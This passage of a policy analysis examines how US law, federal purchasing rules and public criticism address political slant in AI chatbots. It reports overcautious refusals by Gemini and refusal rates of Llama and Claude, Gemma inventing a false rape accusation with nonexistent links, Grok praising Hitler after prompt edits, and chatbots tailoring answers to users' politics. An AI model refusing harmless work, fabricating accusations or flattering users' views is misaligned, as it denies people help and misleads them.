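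There is better evidence on whether slant matters to users. In Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study, readers preferred to use models told to be neutral, and a lawyer could cite this to argue that slant affects which product people choose. But the same readers noticed the slant in the original answers, which makes it hard to argue that a developer hid it from users.

Those readers were looking for slant, though, because the researchers had asked them to rate it. An ordinary user sees one answer at a time, so GPT-5.5's criticism of Christianity might look reasonable to someone who never asks it to criticise Islam. Szóka and colleagues reply that people can easily compare rival chatbots. They can, but if only 8.7 percent check important facts, probably even fewer compare political answers. A survey of what users expect from a chatbot on contested questions would help settle this, and the FTC could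 commission one before it finalises anything.

### Colorado's law

The FTC names one state law, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as a possible cause of deceptive steering. The act, which the state rewrote in May 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC reads it as making AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems. A developer whose tool favours one group when ranking job applicants might adjust the rankings to avoid liability while still advertising that the tool finds the best candidates. The FTC would call that deception, and it argues that federal law overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires such deception.

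No court has tested this argument, and the FTC's own exception for disclosure weakens it. By the FTC's reasoning, a developer could avoid deceiving customers by telling them it had adjusted the rankings, and so obey both laws. The International Center for Law & Economics similarly comments that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act. It also doubts that developers' actual promises would support a deception case.

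A separate case has a better chance of blocking Colorado's law. xAI sued over the original version in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate. A federal court then barred Colorado from enforcing that version or any amended one until the state had finished writing the detailed rules and the court had ruled.

Colorado's law covers automated decisions about people, so the dispute over it has little to do with one-sided answers. A chatbot would answer a question about abortion the same way whether or not the law stayed in force.

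### The autumn subpoenas and state suits

The FTC opened an investigation into AI companies in 2026, but none of its reported demands is known to mention ideology. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

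Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main claims as false promises of safety and misuse of children's data, and reports no claim about ideology.

The states also allege in these suits that OpenAI falsely presented its product as "trustworthy and reliable", and that claim could still matter for slant. If courts treat the phrase as a promise that OpenAI can break, the FTC can more easily argue the same about words like "accurate". If courts call it puffery, the FTC will lose much of the evidence for its theory.

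### The First Amendment objection

Groups from across the political spectrum opposed the proposal. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other civil-rights groups asked the FTC to withdraw it. The free-market R Street Institute (2026) shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state laws but opposes "algorithmic speech policing" by the federal government. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, see a free-speech problem in both Colorado's law and the FTC's plan.

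Public Knowledge and its co-signers rely mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as a bias against conservatives. The Court said that government may not "decide what counts as the right balance of private expression". Applying this to chatbots, the group argues that a developer exercises editorial judgement when it chooses what a model reads, which answers it learns to prefer and what its system prompt contains, and that users have a right to receive the model's output.

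The analogy is good but imperfect, because *Moody* concerned feeds of other people's posts. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's answers are the developer's speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at an early stage of a case that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech. The ACLU (2026) accepts that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI and not others. Arguing that a chatbot's answers are their own speech may also hurt developers in defamation cases, because it makes it hard to claim under Section 230 that the information came from someone else.

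The reply to the objection is that the First Amendment doesn't protect commercial deception. The FTC has already acted against companies that misrepresented AI products, including Workado, over its claims about the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. Public Knowledge and its co-signers support that kind of case. The disagreement is over whether a promise of objectivity can be treated the same way.

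A case about a diabetes book shows one way to separate a product's ideas from the claims used to sell it. The FTC sued Agora Financial over a guide that it advertised as a way to reverse the disease. In 2020 a federal court declined to judge the book's medical theories, but it found that two advertising claims could be deceptive. The ads said that the method had nothing to do with changing your diet, though part of it was about diet, and that it was scientifically proven to work in 28 days, though nobody had tested it.

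By the same reasoning, the FTC could check what a developer tells customers about a model without judging the model's politics, though whether this works depends on the claim.

| Developer's claim | What could prove it false | Must a court judge political content? |
|---|---|---|
| A slogan such as "truth-seeking" | Nothing measurable | Yes, if it treats the slogan as a promise at all |
| A score on a named, published test | The company's records, or a repeat of the test | No, because the company chose the test |
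| A statement that the model has no hidden political instructions | The system prompt and training records | Only to decide whether an instruction is political |
| A general promise of political neutrality | A standard of neutrality that the company never named | Yes |

The claims in the middle rows are the best candidates for a case. A case based on the FTC's own scenario, in which a developer trains a model toward an ideology and advertises it as accurate, is harder to win. More deliberate steering fits the deception theory better, but it also looks more like the editorial judgement that *Moody* protects.

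The disclosure that would avoid liability raises a separate free-speech problem. The Supreme Court allows the government to require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products. A notice that a model puts ideology ahead of accuracy would be neither, especially if its developer believes its choices make the answers more accurate. Public Knowledge and its co-signers think courts would be more likely to uphold a duty to publish existing facts, such as the system prompt.

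### Pressure without a case

Officials can sometimes get what they want without suing. In the early 1960s a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It could not ban books, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and they stopped selling the listed titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

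Public Knowledge and its co-signers see the same danger in the FTC's proposal. A company that can't tell which kinds of steering are illegal will avoid anything the agency might dislike, and the FTC would get this caution without writing a formal rule that companies could challenge in court. They also point out that the proposal came from Executive Order 14365, which built on an earlier order that objected to ideas including critical race theory and "transgenderism". This suggests that the FTC is more worried about one side's ideas than about slant in general.

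There is no public evidence that a developer has changed a model because of the FTC's proposal or Bailey's letters. A developer that did so quietly might commit the offence the FTC describes, since the agency lists public pressure among the reasons a company might secretly steer its model's answers.

Courts can stop this kind of pressure, but slowly. Mike Masnick reported on Techdirt in June 2026 that the FTC had sued a transgender-health nonprofit one month after a federal court found that the agency's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. Masnick is a fierce critic of the FTC, but the sequence suggests that an early court victory may not end a company's legal trouble with the agency.

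### What an order could change

If the FTC won a deception case, the company would usually have to stop making the false claim. xAI, for example, could drop "truth-seeking" and leave Grok unchanged. A required notice would inform users of a slant without reducing it. Neither remedy would correct the bias, although a developer that valued its slogan might improve the model to keep it.

A settlement could go further. The FTC's cases against Workado and against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", both ended in consent orders. A developer might agree to remove a hidden instruction, or to the same repeated testing that a defamation plaintiff could ask for. An order to retrain a model until it is neutral would be much harder to defend. Public Knowledge and its co-signers object that the FTC would then be using a rule about truthful advertising to control the product's design.

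The FTC's commissioners would also have to decide what counts as neutral, and a judge would review their decision if the company fought the case. The FTC talks mostly about accuracy, which suits factual questions, but it doesn't say how a model should treat disputes about values, such as the death penalty. It concedes in a footnote that the line for bias "may be difficult to draw". Public Knowledge and its co-signers warn that a future commission could use the same power over answers on climate science or vaccine safety. A developer might then have to retrain its model when control of the agency changed.

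The government has more freedom when it buys models for its own use. The same three groups accept that it may generally choose what kind of speech to adopt in those models.

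## Attaching neutrality conditions to government purchases

A government that buys a chatbot can make neutrality a term of the contract. A vendor that dislikes the condition can decline the sale and keep selling the same model to everyone else, whereas it could not opt out of a consumer-protection law. A vendor that breaks the condition could lose its payment or its contract but would not normally be fined. As a customer, the government can also ask to see things that a regulator might need a subpoena to get, such as the system prompt or the company's own tests for slant.

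The US federal government has been trying out neutrality conditions on its AI purchases since 23 July 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

### The order and the budget office's memo

Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means a model does not manipulate answers in favour of what the order calls "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), as quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Developers also must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgements in a model's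 outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find them.

That ban covers only intentional judgements, so slant that a model picked up by accident from its pretraining text would not obviously violate it, although the general demand for neutral tools is broader. The ban also exempts judgements that users can find, so a vendor could arguably comply by publishing a slanted system prompt, much as a company could avoid liability under the FTC's proposal by telling users about its steering.

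On 11 December 2025, Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply the order. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but leaves out DEI. Every new solicitation for a language model must include terms on compliance with the principles. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

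An agency must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises how the developer trained and tested the model
- guidance for users
- a way for users to complain about answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary email inbox

Most large developers already publish the documents on this list, and a system card with no score for political slant would satisfy it. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters, training done abroad and changes made to comply with foreign law. It can also ask for the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests. Vought gives the example of testing pairs of prompts on political topics, the design that Anthropic had published a month earlier. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights.

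Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give employees a way to report violations. Agencies should also make the relevant requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor whose model gives a slanted answer should therefore keep its contract if it fixes the problem.

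The memo does not cover national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. It also exempts AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration, and models under free, open-source licences, though agencies should still check those models before using them. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

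### Agencies write their own terms

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, released its first draft clause on 6 March 2026, five days before the deadline. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) kept the reference to DEI and dropped the exception for judgements that users ask for or can find. But contractors would only have to make "commercial efforts" to comply. GSA could test a system at any time with benchmarks that it did not have to disclose. A contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles would have to pay reasonable costs of shutting the system down.

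GSA had planned to add the clause to its main catalogue of contracts that spring. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) reports that GSA postponed the change after companies asked for more time.

The Energy Department missed the deadline by about two months but wrote a stricter clause. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated 8 May, requires that a model not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless the user asks for a particular perspective, so accidental slant could also break the rule. The letter covers only purchases in which AI is a predominant function. For now, it also excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories, because the department has not worked out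 how to apply the rules to research.

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that the draft no longer limited the neutrality duty to "commercial efforts". According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), it barred ideological judgements whether they came from training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. Its enforcement terms were milder than before. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a cap on shutdown costs and a requirement to give contractors written notice and a chance to fix a violation before termination.

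Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the draft, and the complaints included its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). GSA then removed most of the neutrality language, including the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text requires a contractor to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

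| Text | Duty concerning slant | How firm the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of dogmas, no intentional ideological judgements | Firm, but with an exception for judgements that users prompt or can readily find |
| GSA's first draft, March 2026 | Much the same, without that exception | "Commercial efforts" |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | Default answers favour no party, ideology or viewpoint | Firm |
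| GSA's revised draft, June 2026 | No ideological judgements from any stage of development | Firm |
| GSA's final clause, October 2026 | Accuracy and objectivity only | "Reasonable efforts" |

The final clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal regulation. GSA had set no date for that rulemaking when it issued the clause. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, gives 6 November as the scheduled date for adding the clause to the catalogue. Ramsden and Loring (2026) wrote in June that companies already in the catalogue would have 60 days to accept it. If GSA kept to that timetable, they have until early January 2027.

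Vought's memo still seems to require agencies to have vendors promise neutrality, but an agency that wants this promise now has to add its own terms to GSA's. The Pentagon issued templates for such terms on 20 October, seven months after the deadline. Harper reports that they include solicitation and contract language, which each part of the department can adapt to the risk of a purchase.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of an agency refusing, changing or ending a contract because a model was slanted. The government did ban Anthropic's products, but GovWin IQ attributes the ban to a dispute with the Pentagon over acceptable uses of the company's models, and the administration was reconsidering it by April. OpenAI's models lean left on most tests, yet in May the Pentagon included the company in agreements to put AI on classified networks. Those agreements are weak evidence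 of leniency, because classified networks are generally national security systems, which the memo does not cover. Agencies may also have passed over a vendor for slant without disclosing it.

### What happens to one complaint

Suppose an analyst at the Energy Department asks a contractor's chatbot whether the government should subsidise wind farms, gets only arguments in favour, and reports the answer as biased. The department's clause requires the contractor to sort and address such reports, so the first person to examine the complaint may well work for the contractor.

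The clause concerns systematic bias, and a single answer is weak evidence of that, so the model has to be tested, which is also mainly the contractor's job. The department's letter mentions independent testing, but under the clause, the contractor evaluates its own model and gives the government a summary on request. It isn't clear who writes the questions, because the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The tests should include prompt pairs "where feasible", but there is no pass mark and no minimum number of questions or wordings.

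The same model can do well on one test and badly on another, so the vendor could cite a favourable result and the department an unfavourable one, and nothing in the clause would settle the dispute. The clause also has no rule for when accuracy should take priority over balance, as it should if the analyst had asked whether wind farms cause cancer.

If the department "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it can send a written notice. The contractor must then propose and carry out a plan, which may include new tests and changes to the model or its configuration, at no extra cost. Each notice sets its own deadline. If the contractor misses it, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend features, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation, or end the contract. The contractor must also re-verify compliance every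 year unless the department sets another interval. But the contractor doesn't have to repeat the test that exposed the problem, so a modified model could pass on new questions and still give one-sided answers to the old ones.

The same complaint would be handled differently under GSA's final clause. The government could run its own automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content", a term the clause doesn't define. It is unclear whether the wind-farm answer would qualify, since the analyst asked for a view on policy. If every argument in the answer was accurate, the vendor has probably kept its promise of reasonable efforts. The government could still suspend the model, as the clause allows at any time. It therefore keeps the power to act against slant even though the vendor no longer has a clear duty to avoid it.

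### A government version or a better public model

None of these conditions requires a vendor to change the model the public uses. GSA's first draft provided for tests on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so a vendor could have passed by adding a system prompt only for federal employees. The Energy Department accepts configuration changes as a remedy, and the optional tools in Vought's memo include extra instructions a customer can add to a model.

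A prompt is also the cheapest response, although Bladon and Bent found that it may leave much of the slant in place. Resellers may have no other option, since they can't retrain another company's model. Vought concedes that when an agency buys through an intermediary, direct changes to the product depend on whether the developer is willing to help.

If a test were too demanding to pass with a prompt alone, a developer would have to retrain the model it sells to everyone or maintain a separate one for the government. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that GSA's first draft might lead vendors to build costly "government-only" versions, though because of its licence terms, not neutrality. A separate model would need its own testing and updates, an expense most developers would probably rather avoid. But no agency has published a test that demanding.

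The reporting duties could affect more customers than the neutrality terms. Under GSA's final clause, a contractor has seven days to tell the government about a material change that materially increases biased output. To comply reliably, a developer would need to measure slant before each update. If it found an increase, it might fix the problem for all its customers, or it might only send the notice. A fall in models' measured slant since July 2025 would not show that the order caused it, because developers were also facing lawsuits and bad publicity.

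For now, companies seem most likely to respond by adding a system prompt for government users and submitting documents they already have. Federal employees might then get more balanced answers, but people using the same company's public chatbot would see no difference.

### Leverage and political pressure

Supporters can fairly say that purchasing conditions give the government leverage without regulating what a company tells its other customers. Civil servants use these models to serve the whole public, so it is reasonable to want tools that don't favour a party. The free-speech objection is also weaker here than it was against the FTC, because the government is choosing tools for its own use. A large customer can also obtain records that outside researchers lack, and could use them to tell whether a slant came from training or from a system prompt.

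Critics mainly worry about who decides what counts as neutral. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the principles from its revised draft. They argued that terms such as "objectivity" are too vague for developers to build to or measure. An administration could then use its own tests to fail models whose answers it disliked, and vendors might adjust their models to suit its politics.

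They have some reason to worry, because DEI is the only example of dogma in the order's definition of neutrality. A later president could keep the principle and substitute a conservative example. Either way, a vendor with federal contracts would have a reason to watch for the bias that the administration in office complains about most, instead of testing for slant in both directions.

GSA's retreat addressed part of this criticism. In Will's *'Hallelujah'* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist at George Washington University, welcomes the removal of most references to the principles and says the changes show how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final clause leaves less opportunity for "political weaponization", but that an official could still try to coerce a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier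 Foundation wants the government to test models for bias, but objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which an agency could apply to views it rejects. These concerns apply at least as much to the Energy Department's clause, which still has the broad neutrality duty.

BSA, a software trade group, has suggested replacing undisclosed government standards with widely available tests. Vendors would then know what they had to achieve, and outsiders could check whether an agency was applying the same standard to left-leaning and right-leaning answers. But developers could train their models to pass a public test. An agency could reduce that risk by publishing the method, scoring rule and pass mark in advance but keeping the questions secret until after the test. The budget office could add such a rule if it renews the memo in December 2027.

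## Public criticism and competition for users

People who dislike a chatbot's answers can post a screenshot or use another chatbot, even though most of them can't sue its developer or write its government contracts. Publicity about one bad answer can hurt the developer within hours, even if nobody stops using the product. Competition works more slowly and less reliably, because users have to notice a slant, dislike it and switch to a rival that doesn't have it.

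### Gemini's pictures of people

In early February 2024, Google gave Gemini the ability to draw people. Gemini soon produced historically inaccurate pictures, including ethnically diverse Nazi soldiers and American founders. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that the pictures went viral and that Google stopped Gemini from drawing people the same week, on 22 February.

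A day later, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the feature had two faults. Google had tuned it to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity, but had made no exception for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Conservatives saw a "woke" agenda, while Brookings suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias.

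The pause stopped accurate pictures of people as well as inaccurate ones. About six months later, in August 2024, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying customers who wrote in English. Google said it had improved its tests and had asked people to try to provoke bad results, but it gave no figures.

Google's text models later did well on several tests of political balance. The embarrassment may have made the company more careful about politics in general, but no public evidence connects the two.

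### Grok's changing instructions

Elon Musk, who owns xAI, is one of Grok's most prominent critics. In 2025 he complained that it was too progressive, while journalists and users complained about what it posted after xAI tried to fix that. xAI mostly responded by editing the system prompt. The main changes appear in Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* and on programmer Simon Willison's blog.

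| Date in 2025 | What prompted the change | Change to Grok |
|---|---|---|
| February | Users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation | xAI removed it and blamed an employee |
| May | Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations | xAI removed an unauthorised instruction and promised to review future edits |
| 4–6 July | Musk had accused Grok in June of "parroting legacy media" | xAI told it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims |
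| 8–9 July | Grok praised Hitler in posts on X | xAI took it offline for a time and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction |
| 11 July | Unclear | xAI told it not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media |
| 15 July | Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own | xAI told it not to rely on his stated beliefs, but again allowed "politically incorrect" claims |

xAI could patch Grok in about a day. After an edit in early July, Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" in one answer and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

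xAI traced the Hitler posts to a different edit. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, a software update late on 7 July brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI experimented with the instructions to find the harmful lines. Willison (2025) quotes the three it identified. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. On a thread full of hatred, that meant more hatred. Other accounts put more weight on the instruction from the holiday weekend. Either way, a few sentences did the damage.

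The New York Times found that by 11 July xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, mainly those about government and the economy (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). Answers to about a third of the questions, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved left. Brookings thinks retraining is the most likely cause of the rightward shift. The Times' test suggests the prompt was the cause instead, because a business version of Grok without the prompt's instructions gave much more neutral answers to the same questions.

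Musk also wanted to change Grok's training. In June he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. Training on such replies without checking them would have made Grok less accurate as well as more conservative. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, but it had planned the release before the Hitler posts, not in response to them.

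Public outcry got the worst posts removed quickly. It didn't change what Musk wanted from the product, and within a week of the Hitler posts xAI was again allowing it to be politically incorrect. When the owner wants a different slant, bad publicity may limit how extreme the slant becomes without changing its direction.

### Gemma and the senator

Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google makes for developers. At a Senate hearing on 29 October 2025, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn said that Gemma had generated a false child-rape accusation against Robby Starbuck, the activist who was suing Google. In a letter dated the next day, Blackburn (2025) wrote that Gemma, when asked whether she had been accused of rape, had produced a false story about a state trooper during a 1987 campaign, although her campaign was in 1998. The response also included links to news articles that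 didn't exist.

She published the letter on Friday 31 October. Within hours, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. VentureBeat reports that Google said it did this "to prevent confusion" and that developers could still use Gemma through its programming interface.

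The withdrawal applied to one website and did not change the model, so anyone who had downloaded Gemma could go on using it. On 21 November, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published her reply to Google's response in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025). By her account, Google had argued that such inventions are unavoidable in language models and that the removal was enough. She answered with a good argument about false accusations: Gemini did not invent one when asked the same question, so Google evidently knew how to prevent them.

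Her argument about bias is weaker. She wrote that Google's models disproportionately target conservatives, but the examples in her letter were herself and Starbuck. Testing this claim, like Starbuck's own claim of bias, would require asking the model the same question about comparable people on the left and right. Taking Gemma off a website doesn't show whether the model is biased.

Blackburn's criticism put political pressure on Google as well as generating publicity, because a senator can call hearings and write laws. The hearing on 29 October was about "jawboning", in which officials pressure technology companies to suppress speech. Her demand that Google "shut it down until you can control it" looks like an example of jawboning.

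### What fits in a screenshot

Google and xAI reacted fast because anyone could see what was wrong without a scoring rule, as with Google's picture of a Black Nazi soldier. But a chatbot that regularly gives one side of the tax debate its best arguments, and the other side its second-best, may never produce a single answer striking enough for people to share. Journalists can publicise measurements of that kind of slant, as the Washington Post did with ChatGPT, but OpenAI could dispute the newspaper's method, whereas Google could not dispute the pictures.

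Public criticism gives developers the most reason to prevent spectacular failures, and the easiest way to do that is to refuse requests or withdraw the product. Developers also respond sooner to a mistake about a senator or an activist with a large following than to the same mistake about somebody unknown.

### Meta's statement about Llama

Meta acknowledged the less visible kind of slant without a scandal over a particular answer. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, Meta wrote that all leading models "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics, and blamed the kinds of training data available on the internet. It reported three improvements:

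- Llama 4 refused less than 2 percent of requests on debated topics, compared with 7 percent for Llama 3.3.
- Refusals that treated the two sides unequally fell below 1 percent on a set of debated questions.
- Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, and about as often as Grok.

Meta changed the model itself, a more substantial step than the patches to Grok. But it did not describe the questions or the scoring rule, and "half" means little without the starting rate. Llama 4 looked worse in a test of six models that Anthropic designed and ran that November. It refused 9 percent of requests, the highest rate of the six, and came last for even-handedness. The two companies used different questions, and outsiders can rerun only Anthropic's test.

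Meta's explanation is also incomplete because it omits post-training, which Meta controls. The phrase "all leading" models oversimplifies the history. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) cites a 2023 university study in which Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models tested and ChatGPT gave the most left-leaning.

Critics on the left suspected that Meta was moving Llama to the right. Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute called Meta's statement a "pretty blatant ideological play" for the Trump administration's favour. Jesse Dodge, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, didn't see why Meta would boast about fewer refusals, which he considers part of making a model usable for many people. The LGBTQ organisation GLAAD told Axios that Llama 4 had referred to conversion therapy, a discredited practice, in some answers.

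GLAAD gave no count, and referring to a practice is not the same as endorsing it. But the danger GLAAD raised is real, because Llama would become less accurate if it presented conversion therapy and the medical evidence against it as two equal sides. A tester could check whether Llama 4 is less accurate than Llama 3.3 by asking both the same medical questions and comparing their errors.

### What timing can and can't prove

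OpenAI and Anthropic published their work on neutrality while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI". The dates only partly support the idea that the campaign caused the work.

OpenAI published *Intellectual freedom by design* on 15 July 2025, eight days before President Trump signed his order on federal purchases. In it, the company announced new tests for political bias and described several months of feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum. OpenAI published the results on 9 October and called them the product of a "months-long effort". Anthropic published its test on 13 November, four months after the order and four weeks before the budget office told agencies how to apply it.

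*Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the pressure on Anthropic that autumn. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of pushing liberal ideology. But Fortune corrected the article the same day because an earlier version had misdescribed when and why Anthropic began training for even-handedness. Anthropic said this training began in early 2024 and that it had reported on bias in each new model since February 2025.

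The order was signed in July 2025, so it can't have caused training that began in early 2024. It can't have started OpenAI's project either, although a company may act on pressure it expects. The order could still have affected how much effort each company put in, or when it published. With federal contracts at stake, a developer that had been measuring bias privately for a year would have had a good reason to publish in the autumn of 2025, even if its model hadn't changed.

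Timing is better evidence that criticism caused a change when the gap is short and few other explanations fit. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio within hours of Blackburn's letter, after offering it there for months, so the timing is probably not a coincidence. In the case of Gemini's pictures, Google gave its reason for stopping, so the cause doesn't have to be inferred from timing.

For slower changes, comparing companies would help more than looking at when the changes happened. If American pressure made American models more balanced, they should have changed more since early 2025 than models from companies with little federal business at stake, such as Alibaba or Mistral. The comparison would at least show whether all the models were changing in similar ways, though it isn't a clean test because developers train on one another's outputs.

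The closest thing to such evidence comes from Brookings, whose researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in autumn 2025 and compared the results with Rozado's from 2024. They found no sign that mainstream chatbots other than Grok had moved meaningfully to the right. In the quizzes, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly chose an option, but Sonnet 4.5, released that September, refused far more often. Refusing to state its own politics in a quiz doesn't make Sonnet 4.5 evasive in general, such as when it is asked to explain a policy. It refused only 3 percent of the requests in Anthropic's own test.

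### Whether users choose by politics

Usage figures don't show that slant drives people away from chatbots, even the people a chatbot leans against. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February 2026 survey, 44 percent of US adults had used ChatGPT, compared with 24 percent for Gemini, 8 percent for Grok and 6 percent for Claude. ChatGPT led even though readers from both parties had seen the strongest left slant in OpenAI's models.

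Republicans don't avoid ChatGPT either. EMI Research Solutions, a market-research firm, found that 56 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats had used it recently, and the ranking of chatbots was the same in both parties. Price, habit and what comes installed on a phone probably matter far more to most people than how a chatbot answers questions about gun control.

Opinions of the companies have split by party. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, even though tests over those two years kept finding that its models leaned left. People seem to be judging the company, or the AI industry and its ties to the White House, rather than the chatbot's answers.

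Politics affects which AI model people choose when they have several options. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose among models. Participants saw either brand names or neutral labels, and began with either political or general-knowledge questions. Democrats and Republicans chose differently, even though the models' answers probably differed only modestly.

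Participants also picked the same model as before 71 percent of the time. The researchers express this persistence as a number, *ρ*. With four models that are otherwise equally attractive, the probability of repeating a choice is

*P*(repeat) = e^*ρ* / (e^*ρ* + 3)

A repeat rate of 71 percent gives *ρ* = 1.99, which means people were about seven times as likely to choose their previous model as any particular rival. Some may have chosen it again because they liked it, but if much of this is habit, a developer can keep a moderate slant for a long time before it loses many users.

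### Balance or agreement

Users who do switch might go to a more balanced model or to one that agrees with them, and only a switch to a more balanced model rewards a correction. The readers in Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's study preferred neutral answers and, as Harrison reports, trusted them more, but saying so in a survey takes no effort. When a left-leaning answer becomes neutral, Republican readers get both more balance and more agreement, so the result can't show which they wanted.

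Other evidence suggests that many people like chatbots that agree with them. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning one was chosen by 88.8 percent of liberals and 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. More than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, which suggests that politics wasn't their only consideration. The experiment didn't offer a neutral chatbot, so it can't show how many people would have preferred one.

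These results are compatible if people prefer balance to their opponents' slant but often prefer their own side's slant to balance, as conservatives did on abortion in Stray and colleagues' study. A model competing for users would then lose them by leaning against their views and gain them by leaning toward those views. All this evidence comes from the United States, where most voters support one of two parties, and it may not apply to countries with many parties or only one.

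Users also have trouble noticing a slant when a chatbot adapts to them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested chatbots with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, which they revealed before asking the same question. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused most users, though it engaged more with conservatives, without agreeing with them. A conservative who tells Grok about their politics may think it is unbiased, and comparing answers with another conservative won't reveal that liberals are treated differently.

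### Chatbots sold as conservative

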